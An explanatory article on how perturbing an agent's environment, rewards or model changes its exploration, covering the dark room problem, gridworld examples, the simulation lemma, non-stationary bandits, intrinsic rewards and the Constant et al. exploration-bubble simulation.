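# Exploration bubbles and perturbed environments: how changing the world or an agent's model of it changes behaviour

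## The dark room problem and the three things that can be changed

An exploration bubble is a situation that someone has altered so that an agent with a limited picture of the world tries behaviour it otherwise wouldn't. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a rat, a person, a robot or a program that moves a dot around a grid. Constant, Friston and Clark (2024) introduced the term in *Cultivating creativity* while asking how a brain that only predicts could come up with anything new.

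Someone who wants to make such a change can alter how the world responds to the agent's actions, where the rewards are, or what the agent believes about either. A deliberate change to any of these is a perturbation. Perturbations often make behaviour more varied. This is easy to mistake for learning, but an agent can vary its behaviour without finding out anything useful.

The idea grew out of an objection to a theory of the brain, and it makes more sense with the objection in view.

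### Why not sit in the dark?

Predictive processing is a family of theories on which the brain's basic job is to predict its own sensory input and to reduce the error in those predictions. An agent can reduce error by revising a prediction, or by acting so that the prediction comes true. Active inference is the version of the theory that leans on action: agents act to minimise expected surprise under a model that includes their preferences. "Surprise" is a technical quantity here. If the agent's model $m$ gave a sensation $s$ the probability $P(s \mid m)$, the surprise is $-\log_2 P(s \mid m)$ bits, so a one-in-two event carries 1 bit and a one-in-a-hundred event about 6.6. (The "free energy" that turns up throughout this literature is an upper bound on surprise that an agent can actually compute.)

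Nothing happens in a dark, soundproof room that is empty except for a comfortable chair, so an agent there has nothing to predict wrongly. Sun and Firestone (2020) point out in *The Dark Room Problem* that an agent that only minimises prediction error should find such a room deeply fulfilling, whereas people find a few hours in it dreadful.

If prediction error were all that mattered, hunger would not drive an agent out of a dark room, because the agent could perfectly predict that it would get hungrier and then die. Curiosity is a better explanation for leaving, since an agent might accept some error today in order to predict better later. Sun and Firestone reply that people also dance, ride rollercoasters, give to charity and read poetry, and it is far from clear that all of this improves prediction, even over a lifetime.

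The theory's defenders had already answered this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), a conversation between a physicist (Friston, the main architect of the free-energy theory), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). The physicist distinguishes the entropy of the sensations themselves, $H(s)$, from their average surprise to an agent with model $m$, $H(s \mid m)$. A dark room reduces the first to zero, but agents minimise the second. Suppose a person's model assigns "dark and silent" a probability of 0.01 at any moment. The room's own entropy is still zero, but the person experiences 6.6 bits of surprise for every moment spent in it. A cave beetle whose model assigns the same sensation a probability of 0.99 experiences only about 0.014 bits, so it stays in the room while the person leaves. Friston and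 colleagues accept this result, noting that cave-dwelling species are dark-room agents that really exist.

This works, but it makes the principle a tautology. In the same dialogue, the physicist says the tautology is deliberate and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. The information theorist then imagines four camera robots at a football match, all looking at the same patch of pink pixels. All four obey the principle by minimising surprise, but they assign probabilities in different ways and so behave differently. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the patch's edges, another does nothing, a third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag to stare at, and the last recognises an elephant on the pitch and runs away. The physicist answers that only one of the robots will have the lowest average free energy in that stadium, and that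 selection will favour it. The philosopher half agrees, but still worries that the story is "a little bit too accommodating", and that much of what makes a human mind human may have to come from elsewhere.

Sun and Firestone turn that worry into a dilemma. The claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will not stay in them is either false, since people may not hold such predictions, or trivially true, since a matching prediction can be supplied for any behaviour. They compare this kind of explanation to B. F. Skinner's behaviourism, which tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. Skinner said that people who talk to themselves with nobody around to reward them are reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky replied that "reinforcement", used this way, no longer explained anything.

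In the first of two letters in reply, *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) argue that the predictions that drive action are optimistic in a principled way. An animal's body keeps predicting adequate glucose throughout a famine, and the gap between the predicted and actual levels prompts the animal to forage. Whether an agent acts or gives up the prediction depends on how much confidence ("precision") the prediction carries. A hunger striker places more confidence in an ideological expectation than in signals from the stomach. Van de Cruys and colleagues concede that this confidence is at first unwarranted. They also make the larger concession that the theory predicts nothing in particular until one specifies the organism, its niche and its starting expectations, which are exactly what critics had wanted explained.

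Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answered by adding an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the room. Every bodily prediction now comes true, but people would still want to leave. They also object that "optimistic" means predicting what one wants, which brings back the desires that the theory had promised to do without. Pessimistic predictions seem to be a serious problem for the account too. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight and asks friends to keep an eye on them is trying to make their own prediction false, when the theory implies they should be trying to make it true. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) supports the complaint about optimism, although it holds that the dark room is no problem at all. It observes that an agent built to seek out dark rooms would also count as an optimist on this usage.

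The other letter, *Curious Inferences* by Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), gives a mathematical account of the point about curiosity. An agent that must keep error low over a long future has to rank whole sequences of actions, and it ranks them by expected free energy. This score is lower for plans that are likely to bring about preferred outcomes or produce observations that would greatly change the agent's beliefs. So the agent leaves the room to learn things and accepts higher error for a while. Seth and colleagues grant that the approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail, and they describe the free-energy principle as a framework for generating hypotheses that cannot be tested on its own. Sun and Firestone ask how long the long run is (a day? a lifetime?) and give the example of a terminally ill patient who finally takes the trip of a lifetime. Klein (2020), in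 *Predictive Processing*, adds that an answer in the long run is no use when a lion is approaching.

The curiosity reply seems the most useful of these, because one can compute the information term and check it against what an agent does. The others mostly move the explanation into the agent's model without explaining the model itself. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, splits the dark room problem into a negative problem (why agents do not shun all stimulation), a positive problem (why they play and explore) and a triviality problem (whether the theory still has any content). Making surprise relative to a model settles the negative problem, and the positive problem has partial answers. The triviality problem is still open, though Sims suspects that a trivial principle could be useful if it guides work on particular mechanisms. The debate continues in a 2026 review of the textbook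 *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, which quotes a recent restatement of the dark room objection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and repeats the model-relative answer.

A similar trap exists for agents that don't try to minimize surprise. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that an artificial agent driven by internal reward has its own dark room, which is whatever state gives it the most reward.

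### The enlightened room

Constant and colleagues accept the standard answers to the dark room problem but argue that part of the worry remains. The agent leaves the room because its model already contains the belief that it should. Once outside, it still chooses among actions and explanations that its model already contains. Such an agent learns by shifting belief from some of its hypotheses to others. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by how well it fits the evidence, so an unlikely hypothesis can become likely, but one that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the agent sees. The enlightened room problem, as they call it, is how a predictive system could ever seek out something truly different from what it already knows.

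An obvious fix is to let the model grow, using statistical methods that generate new hypotheses as data come in. Constant and colleagues instead propose leaving the model as it is and changing the world around it. An agent's behaviour depends on both its model and its surroundings, so when the surroundings change, the same small set of beliefs and actions can produce a path that nobody has seen before. The researchers give the example of modern artists who prepared a canvas unevenly so that the paint would drip in ways they had not planned. Over longer periods, people build laboratories, studios and institutions that keep changing what their own brains must adapt to.

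A changed world can draw new behaviour out of a fixed model, but it does not add a new hypothesis to that model, and the problem as first stated was about new hypotheses. An outsider can also alter the model itself, which gives the agent something it lacked, but then the novelty comes from the outsider. The 2024 paper tries both kinds of change on simulated agents.

### A robot, a pit and a prize

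Most of the work on perturbations describes the agent's task as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) defines this by four components: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s, a, s')$ that give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $r(s, a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

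A grid of nine squares is enough to show how it works.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | | |
| **2** | | | |
| **1** | start | pit | prize |

The squares are the states. The actions are up, down, left and right, and on a dry floor each always works. Each move subtracts 1 point, the prize adds 10, and the pit subtracts 10. Reaching the prize or the pit ends the run. The short route (up, right, right, down) passes just above the pit and earns 10 − 4 = 6 points. The long route, around the top row, takes six moves and earns 4. A robot that knows all this settles on the short route and takes it every time.

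Tilting the floor and making it slippery perturbs the transition dynamics, so that one sideways move in five takes the robot down one square instead. At B2, the action "right" now leads to C2 with probability 0.8 and into the pit with probability 0.2. The short route now averages 1.7 points, down from 6. The long route averages 3.0 if the robot climbs back up after every slide, so it is now the better of the two.

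With the floor dry, moving the prize to A3 perturbs the reward map. The agent now earns 8 points by moving up twice. It can still follow the old route, but it would lose 4 points and end at an empty square.

We can perturb the agent's model by putting everything back as it was and falsely telling the robot that the floor is slippery. The robot then takes the longer route and collects 4 points when it could have collected 6.

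| What changed | What the robot does if it believes what it is told | Average score | Score of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | short route | 6 | 4 (long route) |
| Transition dynamics: the floor slips | long route | 3.0 | 1.7 (short route) |
| Reward map: the prize moves to A3 | straight up | 8 | −4 (old route) |
| Agent's model: false report of a slippery floor | long route | 4 | 6 (short route) |

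The robot takes the long route both when the floor really is slippery and when it has only been told so. The change helps in the first case and hurts in the second, but the choice of route doesn't show which case it is. A slippery floor also complicates the interpretation of experiments, because it can make a robot's paths vary even when its policy stays the same. A robot that never learns the floor is slippery will sometimes slide back to the start and sometimes end up in the pit. Its paths differ from run to run only because of the floor, since it still makes the same choice in every square.

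### Exploring on purpose and exploring by accident

Usually nobody tells the robot anything, so it has to find out for itself. Amin and colleagues use a distinction that the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun drew in 1992 between undirected and directed exploration. In undirected, or random, exploration, the robot varies its actions without regard to what they would reveal. For example, it might make a random move one time in ten. In directed exploration, the robot uses what it knows about its own ignorance to choose actions for the information they should yield.

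Suppose the robot thinks the floor is equally likely to be dry or slippery. Upward moves never slip, so it learns nothing from them. If it slides on a sideways move, it knows the floor is slippery; if it doesn't, its belief shifts slightly towards dry. On average, a sideways move gives about 0.11 bits of information. This is the same in the top row as right above the pit, but after a slide in the top row the robot only has to climb back up. A directed explorer therefore tests the floor there, while a random explorer tests it wherever it happens to be. With one random move in ten and four directions to choose from, the random explorer will step down into the pit on one visit to B2 in forty, even long after it has learned where the pit is. Amin and colleagues list longer learning times and repeated unsafe actions as the standard drawbacks of random exploration, particularly in robotics. They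 also cite early work in which it was good enough for tasks with few states, so it is reasonable to try on nine squares.

Directed exploration can lose more points than it gains. Ten sideways moves without a slide would lower the robot's belief that the floor is slippery from 50 percent to just under 10. They would also use up 10 points, the value of the whole prize, to help it choose between routes that differ by only a point or two. That is far too much for a single run, but well worth it if the robot will make a thousand runs on the same floor. If the floor keeps changing, what the robot learns becomes outdated, so the value of exploring also depends on how often the floor changes.

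There is also behaviour that is varied on purpose without being a search for information. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, score a plan by how closely the outcomes it makes likely match the outcomes the agent prefers, with both written as probability distributions. Rearranged, the score is a sum of two terms:

value of a plan = entropy of its outcomes + expected utility of its outcomes

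where the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its preferred probability. Give an agent two prizes it likes equally. A plan that always fetches the same prize scores −1 bit, and a plan that fetches each of them half the time scores 0, so the agent alternates. If it prefers one prize nine to one, the best plan still fetches the other one time in ten. Schwartenbeck and colleagues call this exploration and contrast it, fairly, with random behaviour, because the agent is pursuing the spread. But an agent that already knew everything about both prizes would go on alternating for ever. What it has is a taste for variety. The information term that Seth and colleagues rely on is different, since it shrinks as the agent learns.

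### Measuring it

The simplest measure is the number or share of states an agent has visited. On the grid, the short route passes through five squares and the long route seven. Some researchers use the entropy of the visited states, which also reflects whether the agent spread its time evenly or spent most of it in one corner. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (2026) connects this entropy with the attraction to novelty in adults and children, and treats it as distinct both from gaining information and from "empowerment", roughly the pursuit of situations that leave many options open. A count of states doesn't measure what happened in them. A robot blown across the grid by the wind would score well, as would one that visited every square and remembered none of them, while a robot that stood in one place and carefully tested the floor would score badly.

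Movement entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its moves over the available directions. Constant and colleagues use it to measure novelty, with nine possible moves (eight directions and staying put) and so a maximum of $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. The measure ignores the order of the moves and where they lead. A robot on the small grid that repeatedly goes up, right, down and left scores 2 bits, the maximum for four directions, but sees only four squares. Walking in a straight line across an enormous hall would score zero, even if the robot saw something new at every step. A rise in movement entropy after a perturbation therefore shows that the moves have become more mixed, but not whether the agent is exploring or going in circles.

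Another measure is the distance between paths, for instance the number of squares on which two routes differ. Psychologists do something similar with creativity tests when they compute how far apart in meaning a person's answers are. Path distance can detect a change of route that a tally of directions could miss. But the result depends on which path is used for comparison, since two robots can each repeat one route every time and still follow routes that are far apart. The measure is especially easy to misread when the floor is slippery, because the same policy then produces different paths by chance.

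Information gained comes closest to what most people mean by exploration. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2025) writes the gain about an unknown $X$, from learning that $Y = y$, as

$$IG = D_{KL}\big[\,p(X \mid Y = y)\;\|\;p(X)\,\big]$$

which is the divergence between what the agent believes after the observation and what it believed before. To compute it a researcher needs access to the agent's beliefs. That is easy in a simulation the researcher wrote, and hard with a rat. It also counts any shift of belief, including a shift away from the truth. If the floor really is slippery and the undecided robot happens to make one sideways move without sliding, its belief in a dry floor rises from 50 to about 56 percent, and the formula credits it with a small gain. And the hypotheses are the agent's own. A robot whose model has no room for a slippery floor can slide into the pit a hundred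 times and, on the question of the floor, gain nothing.

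## What theory predicts when the world or the reward changes

The simulation lemma sets a mathematical limit on how much worse a robot can do if it keeps its old policy when the floor becomes slippery. Kearns and Singh published the lemma in 2002 in work on efficient exploration, and researchers now use it in many settings where an agent relies on an imperfect model.

### How much a fixed policy can lose

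The lemma compares the value of one policy in two worlds that have the same states and actions. A policy's value is its expected total reward, where a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest possible value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which a policy reaches by earning the full reward at every step.

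The distance between the two worlds comes down to two numbers. The largest difference in reward for any state and action is $\epsilon_R$. The largest total absolute change in the transition probabilities from any state is $\epsilon_T$. If a move always used to work and now fails one time in twenty, 0.05 of probability has left one square and arrived at another, so $\epsilon_T$ is 0.1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original limit on the change in value as

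$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a change of 0.1 in the rewards moves the value by at most 1, while a change of 0.1 in the transitions moves it by at most 4.5, almost half of the policy's maximum possible return. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma for rewards with any maximum, and the transition term grows in proportion to that maximum.

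Transition errors do more harm than reward errors because they compound. If a reward is 0.1 too low, the agent loses 0.1 each time it receives that reward, but its next state is unchanged. A wrong transition puts the agent in a different state, which can affect every later reward. Lobel and Parr construct the extreme case, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and always leads back to itself. In the altered world, the agent has a 5 percent chance at each step of dropping into a second state that gives no reward and has no exit. Its chance of still being in the first state is 95 percent after one step, 60 percent after ten and 36 percent after twenty.

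The value of the good state falls from 10 to 6.9. That is a loss of 3.1, and Lobel and Parr prove that no transition change of this size can do more damage. The older proof arrives at 4.5 because it adds another 5 percent of misplaced probability at every step, so that after twenty steps it has misplaced all the probability there is, and it keeps adding. Their corrected limit is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

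The difference is larger for agents that look further ahead. At $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can earn more than 100. For the same transition change, the old formula gives an upper bound of 495 on the loss, which is meaningless, and the new one gives 83.

These limits hold whichever of the two worlds is the real one, so they also cover an agent with a wrong model. If the agent follows the best policy for its model in the real world, the limit on its loss doubles, to 6.2 in the example, because the model can make a bad policy look better than it is and also make the best policy look worse.

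The actual drop in score can be far below the limit. On the nine-square grid, the slippery floor changed every sideways move by the same amount, but it lowered the short route's score by 4.3 points and the long route's by only 1, because a slide next to the pit is much worse than a slide in the top row. The lemma also does not determine what an agent will do once it knows about the change. If two routes are nearly tied, a tiny change in the floor can make a well-informed agent switch routes with almost no effect on its score.

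### When a changing world is worth exploring

Researchers usually use bandit problems to study how the pace of change affects the value of exploring. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the payoff of the option it picked. In a non-stationary bandit, the payoffs change over time.

Suppose an agent has a steady option and wonders about another one. Checking the other option costs 0.2. There is an even chance that it is better, by 0.2 per step, and if so it stays better until the next change. If $h$ is the chance of a change at each step, it stays better for $1/h$ steps on average. The expected gain from a check is then

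$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{h} = \frac{0.1}{h}$$

which is more than the cost only while $h$ is below 0.5.

| Chance of change per step ($h$) | How long the answer lasts on average | Expected gain from one check | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | for ever | no limit | no limit |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 10 | 9.8 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 steps | 0.125 | −0.075 |

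A check is most valuable in a world that never changes, but the agent needs only one there. If the world changes now and then, what the agent learned goes out of date and it has to check again. Once $h$ passes 0.5, information goes out of date too quickly to be worth collecting, and the agent should stop checking. Exploration should therefore rise and then fall as volatility increases, and some simulations show the same pattern. Shettleworth, Krebs and colleagues, in *Tracking a fluctuating environment*, used a similarly structured model to predict how often an animal should sample a feeding site that fluctuates between good and bad when a steady, middling site is available. They tested the prediction on pigeons.

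Some popular algorithms keep exploring when they should stop. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, show this with a game of two coins in which each head pays a dollar. The first coin lands heads 99 percent of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, and after each toss there is a 99 percent chance that someone swaps it for a new one from the bag. One toss reveals which kind it is, but that coin will almost certainly be replaced before the next toss. The player should therefore ignore the second coin and earn an average of 99 cents a toss from the first.

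Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm, draws one guess about the coins from its beliefs at each step and picks the coin that looks best under that guess. In about half of these guesses, the second coin always lands heads, which beats the first coin's 99 percent. So the algorithm tosses the second coin about half the time and earns at most 75 cents a toss. If there are a great many swappable coins and 99 percent of those in the bag are duds, it earns at most 2 cents a toss.

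Liu and colleagues propose replacing Thompson sampling with predictive sampling, in which the agent imagines a sequence of future payoffs and works out what it should expect now if that sequence were true. When a coin is about to be swapped, future tosses reveal very little about the current coin, so the estimate stays fairly close to 50 percent and never exceeds the first coin's. When the coin is never swapped, the imagined future determines the coin's bias, and the algorithm behaves exactly like Thompson sampling.

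They also give an upper limit on how much less predictive sampling can earn than a rival that sees all future payoffs. Suppose each option redraws its payoff rate with probability $q$ at each step. The limit on the long-run loss per step is zero both at $q = 0$, where the agent has unlimited time to learn a fixed world, and at $q = 1$, where nothing is worth learning. In its simplest form, the limit is largest at $q = 0.5$. In one simulation with four other algorithms, predictive sampling earned the most while exploring much less than the rest.

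The agent must know how its world changes, and in some worlds predictive sampling has no advantage. If an option's payoff has no noise and resets on a fixed schedule, a single imagined payoff from before the next reset reveals the option's present value. At most steps, the agent therefore explores just as much when resets are frequent as when they are rare.

Giving less weight to future rewards is a cruder way to get the same restraint. Burk and Averbeck (2023), in *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies*, simulated a choice between three options in which a new option occasionally replaced an old one. When replacements came more often than the agents expected, an agent with a low discount factor earned more than a patient one because it spent less time trying the new options.

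Exploration doesn't always fall at high volatility, though. In *Not all uncertainty is alike*, Piray (2026) studies options whose true payoffs take a random step up or down at every moment, while the agent sees them only through noise. "Volatility" here means the size of the steps. To measure the value of exploration, Piray uses a thought experiment in which the agent can keep trying an option or retire for good on a fixed salary. The salary that makes the two choices equally good is the option's expected payoff plus an exploration bonus. Piray proves that this bonus never falls as the steps get larger and never rises as the noise gets worse.

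Clean readings are provably worth at least as much as noisy ones, because an agent with clean readings could add noise to them and copy anything that an agent with noisy readings does. Larger steps help because they widen the range of possible payoffs, and the agent can keep an option that turns out well and leave one that turns out badly.

The worked example gives a different result because the advantage there was always 0.2 and each change made the old answer useless. In Piray's world nothing pulls the payoffs back, so the best forecast for an option that has risen is that it will stay where it is, and larger steps create larger gaps between options. More volatility seems to call for more exploration when changes add to the earlier differences between options, and eventually for less when changes erase those differences. Piray leaves sudden jumps, such as swapped coins, as an open question.

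Adding noise to rewards makes an agent more uncertain, and many algorithms explore more when uncertain. In Piray's simulations with four options that differed mainly in noise, Thompson sampling did worse than an agent that never explored. An agent that couldn't recognise noise, and so attributed its uncertainty to changes in the world, explored the noisy options 2.6 times as often as one that could tell noise from change.

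### Bonuses that reward noise

Designers often give an agent an intrinsic reward, a bonus for something such as novelty or surprise that doesn't depend on the task. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, ask what an agent would find out if it maximised such a bonus perfectly. Their example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent must choose permanently between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. Play mode keeps the display on, showing digits the agent controls with buttons and colours that depend on a fair coin. The agent already knows how the display works, and it can observe the alarm in both modes.

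Viteri and colleagues compare ways of exploring by asking whether the record from one could be used to produce a realistic copy of the record from another. By this test, inspecting is strictly better exploration than playing. An agent that inspected can produce a realistic copy of a player's record by keeping its own alarm readings and using coin flips to make up the display. A player can't produce the inspector's answer, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring tomorrow or it might never ring.

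Agents that maximise any of three well-known bonuses choose play anyway. A count-based bonus is larger for observations the agent has seen less often. A player keeps seeing several different symbols on the display, while an inspector sees almost only zeros, so the player earns more of this bonus over any run of at least 64 steps. A prediction-error bonus rewards observations that were hard to predict, and the flips of a fair coin are always hard to predict. Empowerment rewards influence over what the agent will observe next, and a player can always change the digit.

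These bonuses reward unpredictable outcomes even when the agent can learn nothing from them. Each toss of a fair coin carries one bit of surprise, but an agent that knows the coin is fair gains no information from it. An experimenter who adds random flicker to the surroundings of an agent with such a bonus could prompt a great deal of new activity without teaching the agent anything. Rewarding an agent for visiting states evenly can fail too. In a separate three-state example, the best policy for that bonus takes the agent to a random state that reveals nothing and keeps it there.

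Rewards for information gain do better, because they favour inspection in a run of any finite length. Viteri and colleagues also prove more generally that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability, a strictly better explorer always has higher total expected information gain. The guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many worlds, as with an alarm that could ring after any number of steps. Over an endless run, a player who just watches the alarm gains a total of two bits on average, the same as a player who inspects, so total information gain doesn't distinguish them.

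The exact formula for the bonus also matters. Suppose one experiment reveals four unknown bits at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Information gain correctly ranks the first experiment higher, with 4 bits against 3. A bonus that adds up the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities gives the first experiment only 1.875 and the second 3, because it rewards each intermediate change.

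### Random action as insurance

Acting at random can be useful even when the agent learns nothing from it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, training can produce a policy that always takes the same action in a given situation. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for choosing actions randomly, so the agent keeps several ways of doing the task. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that this protects the agent against some changes in its world.

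They illustrate the idea with two options that pay 2 and 1. An ordinary agent always takes the 2. With the entropy bonus at its standard strength, the agent takes the 2 only 73 percent of the time and averages 1.73. Suppose an adversary that knows the agent's policy can cut the two payoffs by $c_1$ and $c_2$, provided that $e^{c_1} + e^{c_2} \le 2$, so it can cut one payoff only by raising the other. Against the ordinary agent, it can push the first payoff down to about 1.31 and raise the second, which the agent never collects. Against the agent with the bonus, the most damaging choice sets both payoffs to 1.62. The agent with the bonus therefore averages 0.27 less than the ordinary agent in the original world, but 0.31 more in the worst case.

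The general proof for changes to the reward map requires only finite rewards and a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. For changes to the transition dynamics, the rewards must also all be positive, which rules out the grid as it stands because every move there subtracts a point. The randomness of the world's responses must be finite. The agent must also train on a more pessimistic reward, which combines the logarithm of the original reward with a term for how unpredictable the next state is. Computing that term requires some knowledge of the dynamics, unless every state is equally unpredictable. Under these conditions, maximum-entropy training raises a guaranteed minimum on the agent's score across a set of altered worlds, and this set can grow as the policy becomes more random. Eysenbach and Levine state that the agent is not robust with respect to the reward it trains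 on.

They also tested the idea on simulated robots. In one task, the robot had to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers added an obstacle after training. The ordinary agent always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes and often got round it. In another task, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole that an adversary had moved. Both agents coped with small shifts, only the maximum-entropy agent coped with shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither coped with larger ones. The entropy bonus had to be large to have this effect. When the researchers moved the puck partway through a run, only the agent with the largest bonus coped with the bigger displacements.

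Adding noise to an ordinary agent's actions was a poor substitute for maximum-entropy training. In a navigation task, the noise helped the agent get past a new obstacle but also sent it into areas with heavy penalties. The maximum-entropy agent had learned to keep its actions steady near those areas and to vary them where it was safe.

These agents succeeded without learning anything about the change, because some of the routes they already used still worked. This kind of robustness is therefore not evidence that an exploration bubble has worked.

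### What the proofs leave open for large agents

These results are hard to apply to a language model or to a robot that steers by camera. The limit in the simulation lemma depends on the largest change in any single state. If one state in a million starts to respond in a completely different way, $\epsilon_T$ is 2, and at a discount of 0.9 even the corrected limit allows a loss of 9 out of a possible 10. This holds even if the agent never visits that state. For a conversation, nobody can list the states, let alone measure how much each has changed.

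Some changes don't appear in the calculation. For example, repainting the puck leaves the transitions and rewards in the designer's description of the task unchanged, so the lemma gives a loss of zero. But the lemma assumes that the policy stays fixed, and a neural network that found the puck by its colour may act quite differently.

The results on exploration describe ideal agents. Viteri and colleagues analyse policies that maximise a bonus exactly, and they treat what an agent would learn in training as a separate question. A large network that falls short of the maximum might explore better or worse than their theorems suggest. The proofs about changing bandits assume an agent that knows the rule by which its world changes and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A researcher can't simply look up a trained network's estimate of $h$ to see whether it is exploring too much. The guarantee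 from random action is also hard to apply in practice. The set of changes it covers depends on the agent's policy, and for a large agent it would be very hard to tell in advance whether a particular change is in that set.

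## The simulation that introduced exploration bubbles

The agents Constant and colleagues built for *Cultivating creativity* are much simpler than a large network. Each has beliefs about nine squares and plans one move ahead, so a reader can work out most of a perturbation's effects on it by hand.

The world is a grid of 100 by 100 squares, with rewards on 250 of them, placed at random. An agent starts at the centre and has 100 trials, each one move long, to reach any edge and collect as many rewards as it can. It sees only its own square and the eight around it, and it can step to any of those eight or stay put.

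Constant and colleagues use "exploration bubble" both for the window and for a situation that someone has perturbed. The window is present in every run, perturbed or not, so the simulation tests the second meaning.

An agent can observe a reward, an empty square, or a special signal that it gets only from the square it is standing on. It prefers rewards to empty squares, and it dislikes the special signal so strongly that it doesn't stand still. The researchers want the agent to reach the edge, but the agent has no preference about the edge and gets there only if its moves happen to lead that way.

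The researchers also switched learning off. An agent always knows what is in its current window, but it never updates its beliefs about how its actions work, and it remembers nothing about squares it has left.

### What the researchers changed

The simulation had four conditions with 100 agents in each. In the baseline condition, neither the reward locations nor each agent's beliefs about its actions changed.

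In the second condition, the researchers altered the agent's model. For each action, the agent has a table of 81 probabilities, one for each pair of starting square and destination in its window. At first, each action leads to one square with certainty. Every ten trials, the researchers added 0.1 to nine randomly chosen entries in each table, then rescaled the columns so that each again summed to 1. The agent always starts a move from the centre of its window, so only the column for the centre square matters, and on average one of the nine additions per action lands there. The researchers call the result a transient expansion of the model, but they don't make clear whether the additions accumulate over the ten rounds or are removed after each one.

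Constant and colleagues say this lets the agent explore states that were previously inconceivable to it. That seems too strong, because the agent could already step to every square in its window. It had only ruled out that the action "up" might take it left.

In the third condition, the researchers left those beliefs unchanged and perturbed the reward map by scattering all 250 rewards again on every trial, so a reward on the agent's left could be gone one move later. In the fourth condition, they made both changes.

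### How an agent scores its moves

The agents rank their moves by expected free energy. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2025), in *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time*, give a formula that, for a single move, comes to

$$G = -\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q(o)}\big[D_{KL}\big(q(s \mid o)\,\|\,q(s)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{q(o)}\big[\ln p_C(o)\big]\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the square where the agent will end up, $o$ is what it will observe there, $q$ stands for the agent's predictions if it makes the move, and $p_C(o)$ measures how strongly it prefers each observation. The first term inside the brackets is the expected information gain about $s$, and the second is the expected utility. A higher value of either lowers $G$, and a lower $G$ is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

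Champion, Bowman and colleagues compare four versions of the formula in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) and find that the literature has no single definition from which the others follow. They could derive all four from one starting point, but only by limiting what an agent may prefer, and nobody has yet rigorously justified that starting point. Constant and colleagues describe their score as information gain plus expected value, which matches the formula above.

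Suppose an agent has an empty square above it and a reward on its left. It is certain that "up" leads to the empty square, so it expects to learn nothing by going up. The researchers then add 0.1 to the entry for the left square in the table for "up". The column holds 1 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.909 and 0.091. The agent now believes "up" will probably take it to the empty square but might take it to the reward.

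If it goes up and finds nothing, it will know that it went up. If it finds a reward, it will know that it went left. Either observation removes all its doubt, so the expected information gain equals the doubt it started with:

$$-0.909 \ln 0.909 - 0.091 \ln 0.091 \approx 0.305 \text{ nats}$$

The expected utility also rises, because the agent's model now gives the move a 9 percent chance of reaching a reward, up from zero. The study doesn't report how strong the preferences were. If the agent prefers a reward to an empty square by 20 to 1, the difference in utility is $\ln 20$, or 3.0, and 9.1 percent of that is 0.27. In total, "up" has improved by 0.58. If the real action still works perfectly, nearly half of that improvement comes from a chance of reward that doesn't exist.

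If both squares are empty, the addition doesn't change the utility. An empty square looks the same whether the agent went up or left, so seeing one doesn't show which way it went, and the information gain is zero.

Constant and colleagues attribute the varied movement in this condition to an "epistemic drive" to resolve the added uncertainty. The example suggests that this drive can rarely influence the agent's movement. With rewards on 2.5 percent of squares, about 82 percent of windows contain no reward next to the agent, and most of the additions in those windows carry no information. In the remaining windows, the agent can step onto the reward, which improves its score by 3.0, compared with 0.58 for the doubtful move. Stepping onto the reward remains the better choice for any preference stronger than about 1.4 to 1.

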